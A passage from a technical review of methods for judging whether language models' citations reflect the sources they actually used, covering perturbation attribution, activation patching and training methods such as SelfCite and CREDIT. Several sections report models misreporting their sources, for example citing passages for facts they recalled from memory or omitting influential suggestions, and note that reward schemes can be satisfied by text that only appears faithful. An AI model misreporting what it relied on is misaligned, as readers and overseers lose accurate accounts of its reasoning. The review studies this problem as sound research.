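Like ContextCite, gSMILE fits a linear model to the results of random edits. It edits individual words of the prompt, and it measures how far the meaning of the output moves instead of how probable the original output remains. The experiments involved no retrieval. The claim about accuracy rests on three models:

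| Model | Published accuracy | Attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 70.0% | 0.84 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 68.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 0.88 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.994, which sounds very strong, but three points can easily fall close to a line. The usual test of significance gives

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.994}{\sqrt{1-0.994^2}} \approx 9.1$$

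with one degree of freedom, and a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The correlations for the two other measures of attribution quality in the paper are about 0.80, with p-values of about 0.41.

Two of the models also have the same AUROC, so the correlation effectively compares Claude 2.1 with the other two and doesn't reflect how much better Claude's attributions were. If Claude's AUROC had been 0.85 instead of 0.88, the correlation would still be 0.994.

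The accuracy figures also come from different sources. GPT-3.5's is a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. LLaMA's is an average from the evaluation company Vals.ai, and Claude's comes from Anthropic's model card. If LLaMA had scored 80% on the same test as the other models, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.4.

Even a reliable correlation would not show that the attributions were faithful, because of how Dehghani and colleagues labelled the words. For each of ten prompts, they labelled the "critical" keywords 1 and every other word 0. In "What is the meaning of life?", the critical words are "meaning" and "life". AUROC therefore measures how often the method ranks the words people consider important above the rest, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. If a model's output depended heavily on the word "What", a method that correctly gave that word a high attribution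 score would get a lower AUROC.

A more relevant test in the paper measures how well the linear model fits the changes in the output. For the question about the meaning of life, the fit explained about 70% of the variation with 32 edits, but only 24% to 43% with 256 edits, depending on the model. The better fit at 32 is probably due in part to the small number of data points. If so, a single weight per word explains less than half of the variation in the output.

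### Ten methods compared on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested influence scores against the labels from their substitution test, a more suitable standard. The test had already classified claims as memory-based or passage-based, and they checked whether ten methods could tell the two groups apart without editing the passages.

The most successful methods look at one position in the answer, the token that carries the disputed value. They compare the model's probabilities for that token with and without the passages. One measures the change in entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token:

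$$H(P) = -\sum_w P(w)\log P(w), \qquad \Delta H = H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr) - H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x, A, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

If the model assigns a high probability to 1940 as the year the bridge collapsed without any passages, adding them reduces its uncertainty very little. A small reduction therefore suggests that the claim came from what the model learned in training. Another method uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

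| What the method measures | Method | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the passages on the disputed token | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.789 |
| | Change in entropy | 0.788 |
| Effect of the passages on the whole sentence | ConSens | 0.699 |
| | Change in sentence likelihood | 0.669 |
| Effect of individual passages | Sufficiency | 0.674 |
| | Leave-one-out, sum over passages | 0.615 |
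| | Leave-one-out, largest value | 0.613 |
| | Necessity | 0.594 |
| Support or preference | Entailment model | 0.514 |
| | TrustMargin | 0.462 |

ConSens compares how well the model predicts an answer with and without the passages. It measures much the same thing as the change in entropy, but averages over a sentence of roughly a dozen tokens, most of which are unrelated to the disputed value.

Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen 7B, with 64 random removals per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605, so it did no better than chance. On the same claims, the version of leave-one-out that takes the largest value scored 0.541, so more random removals didn't help.

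This result is compatible with ContextCite's good performance in Nematov and colleagues' experiments, which tested how well it predicted the effects of removing documents. The labels here instead record how the model responded to a false value. Abbas and colleagues explain the difference this way: removal takes away support for every possible value at once, whereas substitution makes the model choose between two. If the model learned the year of the collapse during training, it may still answer 1940 when passage 1 is removed but answer 1967 when the passage gives that year.

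The comparison's ranking of the broad groups is more reliable than the small differences within them, because Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite only on Qwen 7B, which had just 35 memory-based claims. They also wrote their own versions of the other influence methods instead of running the published software.

### What the model knew and what it used

The change in entropy, one of the best detectors, had an average AUROC of 0.77 on the five larger models, but so did entropy measured without passages. The passages therefore added almost nothing to the detector. The change in entropy did much better on the smallest model, but that model had only six memory-based claims. Entropy and log-probability measured with the passages in the input were close to chance on the five larger models, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58.

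The detector therefore mostly finds claims that the model was confident about before it read any passages. These claims are more likely than others to come from memory, but most don't. The counts for Qwen 7B, calculated from the published rates, show how often a model can know something without using that knowledge.

| | Followed the edited passages | Kept the original value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
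| Could state the value without passages | 191 | 29 | 220 |
| Could not state it without passages | 199 | 6 | 205 |

For the 220 claims in the first row, removing every passage did not change the value, so by a removal test the passages had no influence. But the model followed the edited passages in 191 of these claims, so by a substitution test the passages determined the answer. The tests disagree in the opposite direction on 6 claims in the second row, which brings the total to 197 of the 425 claims, or 46%. For those 6, other text in the passages may have helped the model recall a value that it could not produce without them.

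Both tests are valid, but they measure different things. Removal shows whether the model needs the passages to give this answer, which matters to a developer who wants to know what happens if the retriever fails. Substitution shows whether the passages can override what the model learned in training, which matters to the hospital that replaces an old dosage guideline. For the 191 claims, the model didn't need the passages but would follow them if they changed.

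Neither result shows whether the model drew on the passages or its memory for its original answer when the two agreed. The influence scores are uncertain for the same reason. Among the 220 claims that Qwen 7B already knew, the AUROC of the change in entropy fell from 0.776 to 0.651. Abbas and colleagues conclude that separating knowledge from use is still an open problem. They did not test methods that use the model's attention or hidden states, which might contain information that its output probabilities lack.

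### Why flagging did not pay

A developer could still use an imperfect detector to warn readers about citations that may misreport where a claim came from. Abbas and colleagues calculated whether this would improve provenance honesty, which they define as the share of claims whose origin a system presents truthfully. Without warnings, Qwen 7B's provenance honesty is 91.8%, because the other 8.2% of its claims come from memory but carry citations.

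Each correct warning fixes a misleading citation, and each wrong one casts doubt on a good citation. Let $q$ be the share of warnings that are correct, and suppose that missing a memory-based claim is $c$ times as bad as giving a false warning. The expected gain per warning is

$$qc - (1-q) = q(1+c) - 1,$$

so warnings help only if $q > 1/(1+c)$. If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the warnings have to be correct. The highest share on any of the six models was 45%, on Qwen 14B, and that model came closest because more of its claims came from memory, not because the detector was better at finding them. The best policy was to give no warnings at all.

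This conclusion assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. A false warning only sends readers to check a sound citation, while a missed claim gives them a false account of its origin. If a miss is three times as bad, warnings reduce the total harm from errors when more than a quarter of them are correct. With that weighting, they reduced it by 32% on Qwen 14B, 7% on Qwen 1.5B and 3% on Llama 8B, but not at all on the other three models. At five to one, the reduction on Qwen 14B reached 46%, but this required flagging 35% of the claims. The formula also doesn't account for readers who may stop checking warnings after finding that most are wrong.

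These calculations assume that the detector is given the value to examine, as it was in the experiment, where the software had chosen the value. A deployed detector would have to scan every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious one. When Abbas and colleagues tried this on Qwen 7B, AUROC dropped from 0.760 to 0.668, and the detector ranked the right number first in only 51% of answers, compared with the 26% expected by chance. The scan needs only two passes through the model, one with the retrieved text and one without, while ContextCite needs between 32 and 256.

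## Tracing citations inside the model

The detectors that Abbas and colleagues compared used the model's text and output probabilities, and the best of them mostly measured what the model had already learned. A model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, can help with the narrower question of whether the computation that writes a citation depends on the computation that produced the answer. If a model writes "[1]" because it took the November date from passage 1, disturbing the computation behind the date should affect the citation. But the citation doesn't depend on where the date came from if the model writes "[1]" because the question and passage 1 both name the bridge.

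### Copying activations between two runs

Transformer language models keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers process each position separately, and researchers often treat them as the main store of facts from training.

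In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the copied part can be as large as a layer or as small as a single neuron. Copying from the run that shows a behaviour into the run that lacks it is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising.

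Van Dort and Heuss used both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with short factual questions based on the PopQA dataset. The model answered each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with a distractor. For a question about Uganda's capital, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The distractor had the same structure but gave a different fact, so it might have named the capital of Peru. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

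After the answer, the model can open a citation with a bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let $d$ be the bracket's logit minus the full stop's, where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}.$$

Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. A patch that raises the distractor value to −2 scores 0.25, so it restores a quarter of the preference for citing. To reduce noise, van Dort and Heuss kept only questions that shared one sentence template and for which the two documents led to clearly opposite choices.

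### The components behind a citation

No single component controlled the citation. Van Dort and Heuss found many heads and MLP layers that contributed, at these places in particular:

| Place | Effect of patching |
|---|---|
| "Uganda" in the document, first MLP layer | Helps restore the citation |
| "Uganda" in the question | Can restore or break the citation |
| Layers 10 to 20 | Restoring one head typically recovers 10% to 30% of the preference for citing, but corrupting head 8 in layer 15 removes over 60% |
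| Last tokens of the answer, later layers | Raises the bracket relative to the full stop |

The second row is the most interesting because the question has the same words in both runs, so only the preceding document can change the activation at "Uganda". Van Dort and Heuss interpret this activation as marking a name that has already appeared in the document.

They then scaled the outputs of these components. Multiplying them by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying the outputs of a stricter selection of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

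Across all of PopQA, however, turning the components up produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, which is useful to a developer, without distinguishing correct citations from spurious ones.

The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite every required document and no others. At a factor of 1.3, the number of questions with both a correct answer and correct citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, which is still under 2%.

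### Does the citation bypass the answer?

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a heuristic process can generate the citation in parallel with the answer. The flag in the question supports this, because it forms before the model writes any answer. They also expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the model's representation of the answer, but it was not among the most decisive influences. The repairs on PopQA are also consistent with their conclusion, since they changed the citations without changing the answers.

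The evidence about the answer's representation is the hardest to interpret. The model chooses between the bracket and the full stop at the answer's last token, so every influence on that choice must reach that token. The paper reports a cluster of effects at those tokens, and describes a correct answer token as necessary for a citation but not sufficient. The low influence of the answer's representation must therefore refer to something narrower, presumably what the model represents about the answer before the other signals reach that position.

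Even that narrower result could come from the direction of the patching. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising and denoising estimate different quantities. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the preference for citing, where $m$ is 1 if one component has its activation from the relevant run and 0 if it has the distractor's, and $r$ records the same for the rest of the model. Then

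$$\underbrace{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{denoising}} + I,$$

where $I$ is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Two simple rules for citing show how much this matters.

| The model cites if | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the component and the rest signal relevance | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one signals relevance | 1 | 0 | −1 |

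Van Dort and Heuss found that citations were easy to disrupt and hard to induce, which resembles the rule in the first row. Under that rule, several heads could each remove 60% of the preference for citing, so the figure for head 8 is not its share of the total effect. Their published maps of token positions show the results of denoising. If a citation requires both a matching name and an answer taken from the document, restoring only the answer's representation would have little effect, even though the citation depends on it.

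The size of the interaction varies with the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both methods, and the rankings correlated at 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On tasks with less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. The documents about Uganda differ from the distractors in names and facts, so the two methods could well disagree here.

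A more basic objection is that matching names may be part of reading the document. A model has to find the sentence about Uganda before it can take the capital from a document, and the same match could then trigger the citation. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a gate that signals whether the prompt contains a memory worth reading, and suggests that a model may use such a signal to decide whether to consult its context. If Llama has a gate like this, it could produce the citation without using its answer and still usually cite the right source.

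| What the name match controls | Where the answer comes from | Is the citation process-faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The answer and the citation | The document | Yes |
| Only the citation | The document | Yes, by luck |
| Only the citation | Memory | No |

The citation doesn't depend directly on the answer's representation in any of these cases, so a weak effect there doesn't distinguish them. The HotpotQA result gives some support to the first row. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the citation components, the share of correct answers also rose from 55% to 64%, so at least some of those components probably affect the answer.

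The distractors also make it hard to judge how shallow the match is. A sentence about Peru differs from the relevant document in both country and fact, and the model could be responding to either difference. A distractor such as "Uganda lies on the equator" would name the right country without giving the answer. If the model cited that sentence for Kampala, it would be much stronger evidence of a shallow heuristic.

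Van Dort and Heuss acknowledge that they did not map how the model produces its answers. One way to start would be to combine patching with a substitution test. Suppose the document names Jinja, another Ugandan city, as the capital, and the model answers "Jinja [1]". An experimenter could replace the flag on "Uganda" in the question with its value from the distractor run. If the model switched to Kampala and dropped the citation, one signal would control both the answer and the citation. If it still answered Jinja but without the citation, the processes behind the answer and the citation would be separate at that point.

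### MIRAGE

A developer can discard the citations a model writes, rather than explain them, and derive new ones from the model's internals. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, an early two-step method of this kind.

It first finds the answer's context-sensitive tokens. For each token $y_i$, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passages, keeping the earlier text of the answer fixed:

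$$m_i = \sum_w P(w \mid x, A, y_{<i}) \log \frac{P(w \mid x, A, y_{<i})}{P(w \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

A token counts as context-sensitive if $m_i$ exceeds a threshold. Qi and colleagues either tuned the threshold on human labels or set it one standard deviation above the average $m_i$ of the answer's tokens.

The second step traces each of these tokens to the passages. Let $y_i'$ be the token that the model would have written without them, and $e_j$ the vector that represents token $j$ of the passages. The influence of that token is the size of a gradient,

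$$a_{ij} = \bigl\lVert \nabla_{e_j}\bigl(p(y_i) - p(y_i')\bigr) \bigr\rVert_2,$$

with both probabilities calculated with the passages in the input. The gradient measures how much a tiny change to a passage token would alter the model's preference for $y_i$ over $y_i'$. MIRAGE keeps the passage tokens with the highest values, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

Suppose the model writes "June" in the bridge answer when given the passages, but would write "July" without them. The first step should flag "June". The second step looks for the words that make "June" more likely than "July", and probably finds "June" in passage 1.

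"November" is harder to trace. If the model would write it with or without the passage, its probabilities may barely change, so the first step may not flag the word. Even if that step did flag it, $y_i$ and $y_i'$ would be the same token, so their difference and every gradient would be zero. MIRAGE therefore has the same difficulty as the output-based scores when a passage repeats something the model would write without it.

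### Agreement with labels of support

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human labels on 1,144 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. With the top 5% of passage tokens, its results matched the labels on 83.4% of examples without tuning and 86.7% with tuning. Results from the entailment model TRUE matched on 84.2% after machine translation into English and 68.0% without translation.

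Long answers to ELI5 questions had no human labels, so their citations were scored against TRUE. The citations that two models had written were removed, and MIRAGE added its own to the same text. For Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE's F1 was 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. For LLaMA 2 7B, the gain was small, from 26.0 to 27.6, because MIRAGE's higher recall came with lower precision.

The annotators and TRUE judged only whether a document supported the answer, so none of these figures validates MIRAGE as a measure of which documents the model used. Suppose the document supports the answer in 60 of 100 answer-document pairs, and the model used the document in 50 of those 60 and in 5 of the other 40. A method that traced the model's use perfectly would agree with the annotators on only 85 pairs, while one that ignored the model and checked only for support could agree on all 100. Tuning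 the threshold to human labels may even make MIRAGE worse at tracing use. Qi and colleagues describe these comparisons as measuring plausibility.

Qi and colleagues also examined disagreements between TRUE and MIRAGE by hand. In one example, Zephyr was asked how a library book's bar code sets off an alarm. It wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad, and cited a document about stopping a home siren that way. TRUE accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found no source for the sentence. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document describes cancelling an alarm, not preventing one. But that only shows that the document doesn't support the sentence. An answer about library books is unlikely to mention a keypad unless the model had read about one, so Zephyr probably did use the document and misreport it, in which case MIRAGE missed the source.

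*FACTUM* has a similar limitation. It uses a model's activations at the citation marker to predict whether the cited document supports the claim, with an AUROC of up to 0.737. In both Llama models tested, correct citations coincided with larger updates from the MLP layers, which the paper interprets as the model's memory corroborating the document. A post-rationalised citation also draws on memory, so it could coincide with the same larger updates.

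### Components that respond to a retrieved sentence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, studied the part that van Dort and Heuss left out, which is how retrieved text affects the answer. They removed one sentence of the context at a time to find the one with the greatest effect on the output, and then looked for the components that responded to it. For each attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they calculated

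$$J^{\ell,h} = \sum_i \text{JSD}\bigl(P^{\ell,h}_{\text{full}}(y_i),\; P^{\ell,h}_{\text{removed}}(y_i)\bigr),$$

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with the sentence present and with it removed. They scored MLP layers in the same way. To get probabilities from a single component, they used the "logit lens", which treats the component's output as if it came from the model's last layer.

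In Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the attention heads that responded most were mainly in the higher layers, while the MLPs that responded most were mainly in the middle and higher layers. In one example, a passage said that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and Qwen2 1.5B answered that a mosquito has two. Removing that sentence from the passage affected the word "two" more than any other word in the answer. "Two" became the leading candidate only after the MLP in one of the last layers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that MLPs add knowledge from training. If so, a single word can depend on both the passage and what the model learned in training.

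A component's output changes whenever its input does, so the scores show where a sentence's effect is visible but not where it arises. Li and colleagues therefore switched components off. Disabling the ten highest-scoring heads changed the output by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads, but the random results varied so much (±0.76) that the ranges overlap. They also weakened high-scoring components that were pushing the output away from the answer. On 200 questions, hallucinated answers fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, a difference of about ten questions, while weakening random components lowered the rate only to 12.7%.

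Other parts of the evidence are weaker. As a cross-check, *FACTUM* reports rank correlations with a second measure of importance, but the printed values are between 6.65 and 8.06, and a correlation can't exceed 1. *FACTUM* also criticises the logit lens as an unreliable guide to what a model represents in its middle layers.

Comparing these components with the ones that produce citations would help settle whether the two processes are separate. The published results can't be used for this comparison because van Dort and Heuss studied a different model on a different task, and one model's components have no fixed counterparts in another.

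### Unusual states and narrow prompts

Even if intervening on a component changes the output, the unedited model may not use the component that way. Patching combines activations from two prompts, and the mixture may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Makelov and colleagues patched one direction within an MLP layer and cut a measured preference by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer changed it by only 8%. Patching the direction had activated a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

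Van Dort and Heuss patched whole components, so this illusion is less of a worry for their map. Multiplying many outputs by 1.2 or 0.6 is riskier. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) can check such cases by measuring how far an edited activation lies from the range seen in ordinary runs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared its edits with equally large disturbances at a neighbouring token, which had much less effect. Van Dort and Heuss report neither kind of check.

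A stricter approach uses only activation values that occur naturally. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) gave models false claims that were either stated confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or presented as unverified rumours. Models accepted the confident claims far more often. The researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished the two forms, and swapped only the values along it between matching prompts. This narrowed the gap in acceptance by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions had almost no effect. These figures combine the effects of swapping in both directions, so each swap alone closed on average only half as much of the gap. The direction is therefore part of how these models choose between context and memory, but apparently not most of it.

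The direction Shih and colleagues estimated also worked poorly on a new subject. When estimated from questions about colours, it closed 8.5% of the gap on questions about materials, compared with 57.4% when estimated from materials. *Memory vs. Context* describes a similar instability in earlier research, where a slight change in the degree of conflict could switch attention heads from favouring the context to favouring memory. A map of citation components made from one-sentence documents may therefore not apply to a prompt with five long passages.

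*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists what would make a strong case for a mechanism: patching restores the behaviour, removing the components destroys it, a simpler circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The citation study has good evidence of disruption and partial evidence of restoration and transfer. It has not isolated a simpler circuit that produces citations on its own.

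All of these methods need access to a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. Qi and colleagues considered running a closed model's answers through an open model and tracing them there. They warn that this would probably undermine the result, since the open model would not have written the same text. The trace would show how the open model responds to the passages, which may differ from how the closed model used them.

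## Training models to report which sources they used

People who use a closed model can't trace its activations. If developers could train the model to report its sources correctly, readers could learn which sources it used without access to its weights. What the model learns depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a model recalls that the bridge collapsed in November and would write this without any passages, but cites passage 1 for it. The table shows how four kinds of reward score this citation.

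| What earns the reward | Result for the recalled date with a citation to passage 1 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | Full reward |
| A citation that a verifier accepts | Full reward |
| A citation to text whose removal makes the statement less probable | About zero, but leaving the citation out earns no more |
| A correct report of whether the answer depends on the passage | No reward, because the correct report is that it does not |

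Only a reward for correct reports of dependence gives the model a reason to leave the citation out.

### Correct answers and supported reasoning

Rewarding search agents only for correct answers did not greatly improve their citations in the planting experiments. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that explain how they classified a text. Training them on the correct classifications often raised their faithfulness scores by less than 0.01, or lowered them. Training on explanations constructed to fit the models' own predictions raised the scores of the 13-billion-parameter models by 0.09 to 0.29.

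Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added rewards for the reasoning of search agents such as Search-R1. These agents alternate between written thoughts, search queries and retrieved text until they give an answer. The paper defines three kinds of faithfulness:

- think-search faithfulness, which is whether a query follows from the thought before it;
- information-think faithfulness, which is whether the thought after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text;
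- think-answer faithfulness, which is whether the last thought supports the answer.

The agents already scored well on the link between thoughts and queries, so the reward leaves it out:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}.$$

A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model assigns $R_{\text{info-think}}$ based on the retrieved text and the thought that follows it. $R_{\text{think-answer}}$ depends on whether the answer appears word for word in the last thought. The table gives averages over seven question-answering benchmarks.

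| Training | Correct answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with an added reward for correct format | 43.6% | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Search-R1 with both faithfulness rewards | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.870 |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that more faithful reasoning leads to more correct answers, but the evidence is mixed. The agent with the format reward answered about as well as the original, although its faithfulness scores were far lower. In the main experiments, the faithfulness rewards were introduced gradually after the first pass through the training data. Applying the information-think reward from the start instead raised the information-think score from 0.697 to 0.766 but lowered the share of correct answers from 44.7% to 43.3%.

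"Faithful" here means source-faithful, and the text that needs support includes the agent's thoughts. Every score compares one piece of text with another, and none involves running the agent without the retrieved text. An agent that recalled the year of the collapse from memory could therefore earn the full reward by writing a thought that repeats the year from passage 1. The improvement in information-think faithfulness may also be overstated, because the same model supplied this reward during training and graded the trained agents.

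### SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward influence instead. Their models answer questions about long documents and cite individual sentences. For a statement with cited sentences $E$ from the full text $A$, the reward is the sum of the necessity and sufficiency scores defined earlier:

$$R(E) = \text{nec}(E) + \text{suf}(E) = v(E) - v(A \setminus E).$$

The term $v(A)$ cancels. The reward is high if the model would probably write the statement from the cited sentences alone and probably wouldn't write it from everything else.

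Separately, the two scores distinguish passages that are each enough to support a statement from passages that must be combined, but their sum does not. In the earlier examples, two passages both gave the November date, while the weather in Savrak required combining two passages. Using probabilities instead of their logarithms, as before, the reward in both cases is 0 for citing one passage and 0.35 for citing both. The model therefore gets a higher reward for citing both passages for the November date, although one would be enough. If the model would be just as likely to write a statement without any passages, the reward is 0 whether or not it cites any.

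Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained to cite. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then used 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. Because the chosen citations tended to be longer, the team added random nearby sentences to the rejected ones so that the model couldn't simply learn to cite more. On HotpotQA, training with this padding raised citation F1 from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered F1 to 60.5.

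Across five datasets, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with sampling, to 77.9 with training and to 79.1 with both. Chuang and colleagues measured this F1 by asking GPT-4o whether the cited sentences supported each statement. The result shows that rewarding influence can improve support, as one would expect, since a sentence that makes a statement more probable will often support it. Chuang and colleagues say they want citations to show what the model used, but the F1 doesn't test that.

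### How CREDIT labels influence

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, train the report itself, with a method called CREDIT. The prompt tells the model to end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names the information that the answer depends on, or says "none". CREDIT doesn't use a reward. It fine-tunes the model on its own responses after correcting that line:

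1. The model answers a question with a piece of information in its input, such as a passage that points to a particular answer.
2. It answers the question four more times without that information.
3. A language-model judge compares the answers, and a rule labels the information influential or non-influential.
4. Software rewrites the "RELIED ON" line to match the label, leaving the reasoning and the answer as they were.
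5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten responses.

Let $a$ be the model's answer with the information, $a_s$ the answer that the information points to, and $c$ the number of the four other runs that also give $a_s$. The rule is

$$\text{influence} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a_s \text{ and } c \le 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } a \ne a_s \text{ or } c \ge 3,\\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

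Suppose a passage says that the bridge collapsed in 1940 and the model answers "1940".

| Runs without the passage that give 1940 | Label | "RELIED ON" line for training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Influential | Names the passage and adds "I would not have given this answer without it" |
| 2 | Unscored | The example is dropped |
| 3 or 4 | Non-influential | "None" |

To score the reports, Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

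$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(P(\text{credited} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not credited} \mid \text{non-influential})\bigr).$$

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most information has no influence. If that were true in 80% of cases, a model that always wrote "none" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as for a model that credited everything or guessed at random.

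### Results for user suggestions

Zhou and colleagues first tested eleven frontier models without this training, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 1,708 questions that came with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the non-influential suggestions, so its balanced accuracy was $(0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53$.

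This part of the study did not test retrieved passages, which models may credit even when the passages did not influence them. Before training, Qwen3-8B never credited an influential suggestion in the main test, but with passages from the FaithEval benchmark, it credited 98% of the influential ones and 65% of the non-influential ones.

The table compares ways of improving Qwen3-8B's reports about user suggestions. All the scores are for the final "RELIED ON" line.

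| Version of Qwen3-8B | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| Untrained, with an instruction to name only information that changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained on CREDIT's lines in shuffled order | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
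| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

Shuffling kept the format of the lines but broke their connection to the labels, so the improvement must come from the labels. Two more CREDIT training runs scored 0.87 and 0.90.

The model trained on its reasoning had learned to write in that reasoning that the suggestion was shaping its answer. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at chance. One possible cause was that many of its training examples still ended with the original "none". When Zhou and colleagues repeated the training without using that line, the reasoning scored 0.73 and the final line scored 0.50. A developer therefore can't assume that honest reasoning will lead to honest citations in the text users see.

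Some of the 0.86 is easy to achieve. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 across the models and question sets, because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. Readers can already see whether the answer matches, so it is more useful to test whether the report can distinguish influential from non-influential suggestions when it does. On those answers, the rule always scores 0.50, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 in the main test and from 0.52 to 0.74 on the 1,708 questions.

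### Results for retrieved passages

Zhou and colleagues report improvements on all four kinds of information in the training data: user suggestions, retrieved passages, search-tool results and answers from another AI. For passages, they tested Qwen3-8B on 200 science questions from FaithEval, each with a passage that supports a wrong answer. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three training runs. The trained models still credited 86% to 92% of influential passages, but only 21% to 38% of non-influential ones.

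The training has to include passages or something similar. A model trained only on user suggestions scored 0.56 on FaithEval, worse than the untrained model, and credited only 15% of the passages that influenced its answers. Zhou and colleagues also tried RAMDocs, a collection of retrieved documents that includes misinformation, but those documents influenced too few answers to give a useful score.

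FaithEval differs from ordinary retrieval in two ways that probably make the task easier. First, a model would seldom give the passage's wrong answer on its own, so checking whether its answer matches the passage may already reveal most of the passage's influence, as it does for wrong suggestions. Second, each question has only one passage. When Zhou and colleagues put two conflicting pieces of information in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion and a search result, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.64 before training to 0.75 after.

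Zhou and colleagues did not test passages that agree, which are common in retrieval and can be mislabeled. If two passages both date the collapse to 1940 and the model doesn't know the date, removing only one of them changes nothing, a problem that leave-one-out scores share. The rule would label both passages non-influential, and the "correct" report would be "RELIED ON: none", although the model needed at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that finding joint effects would require removing combinations of passages.

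### Errors after training

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses, about one in six, across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. In 197 of the errors it omitted influential information, and in the other 142 it credited information that the rule had labelled non-influential. Annotators examined 50 errors of each type.

In 48 of the 50 cases of false credit, the model would have given the same answer anyway. For example, a user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model had answered "32" in all four runs without the suggestion, but it reported that it would not have said so without the user. Such errors were more common when the model was less sure of the answer. Among answers that agreed with the information, the model gave false credit in 40% of cases when three of the four runs without the information had produced the same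 answer, and in 16% when all four had.

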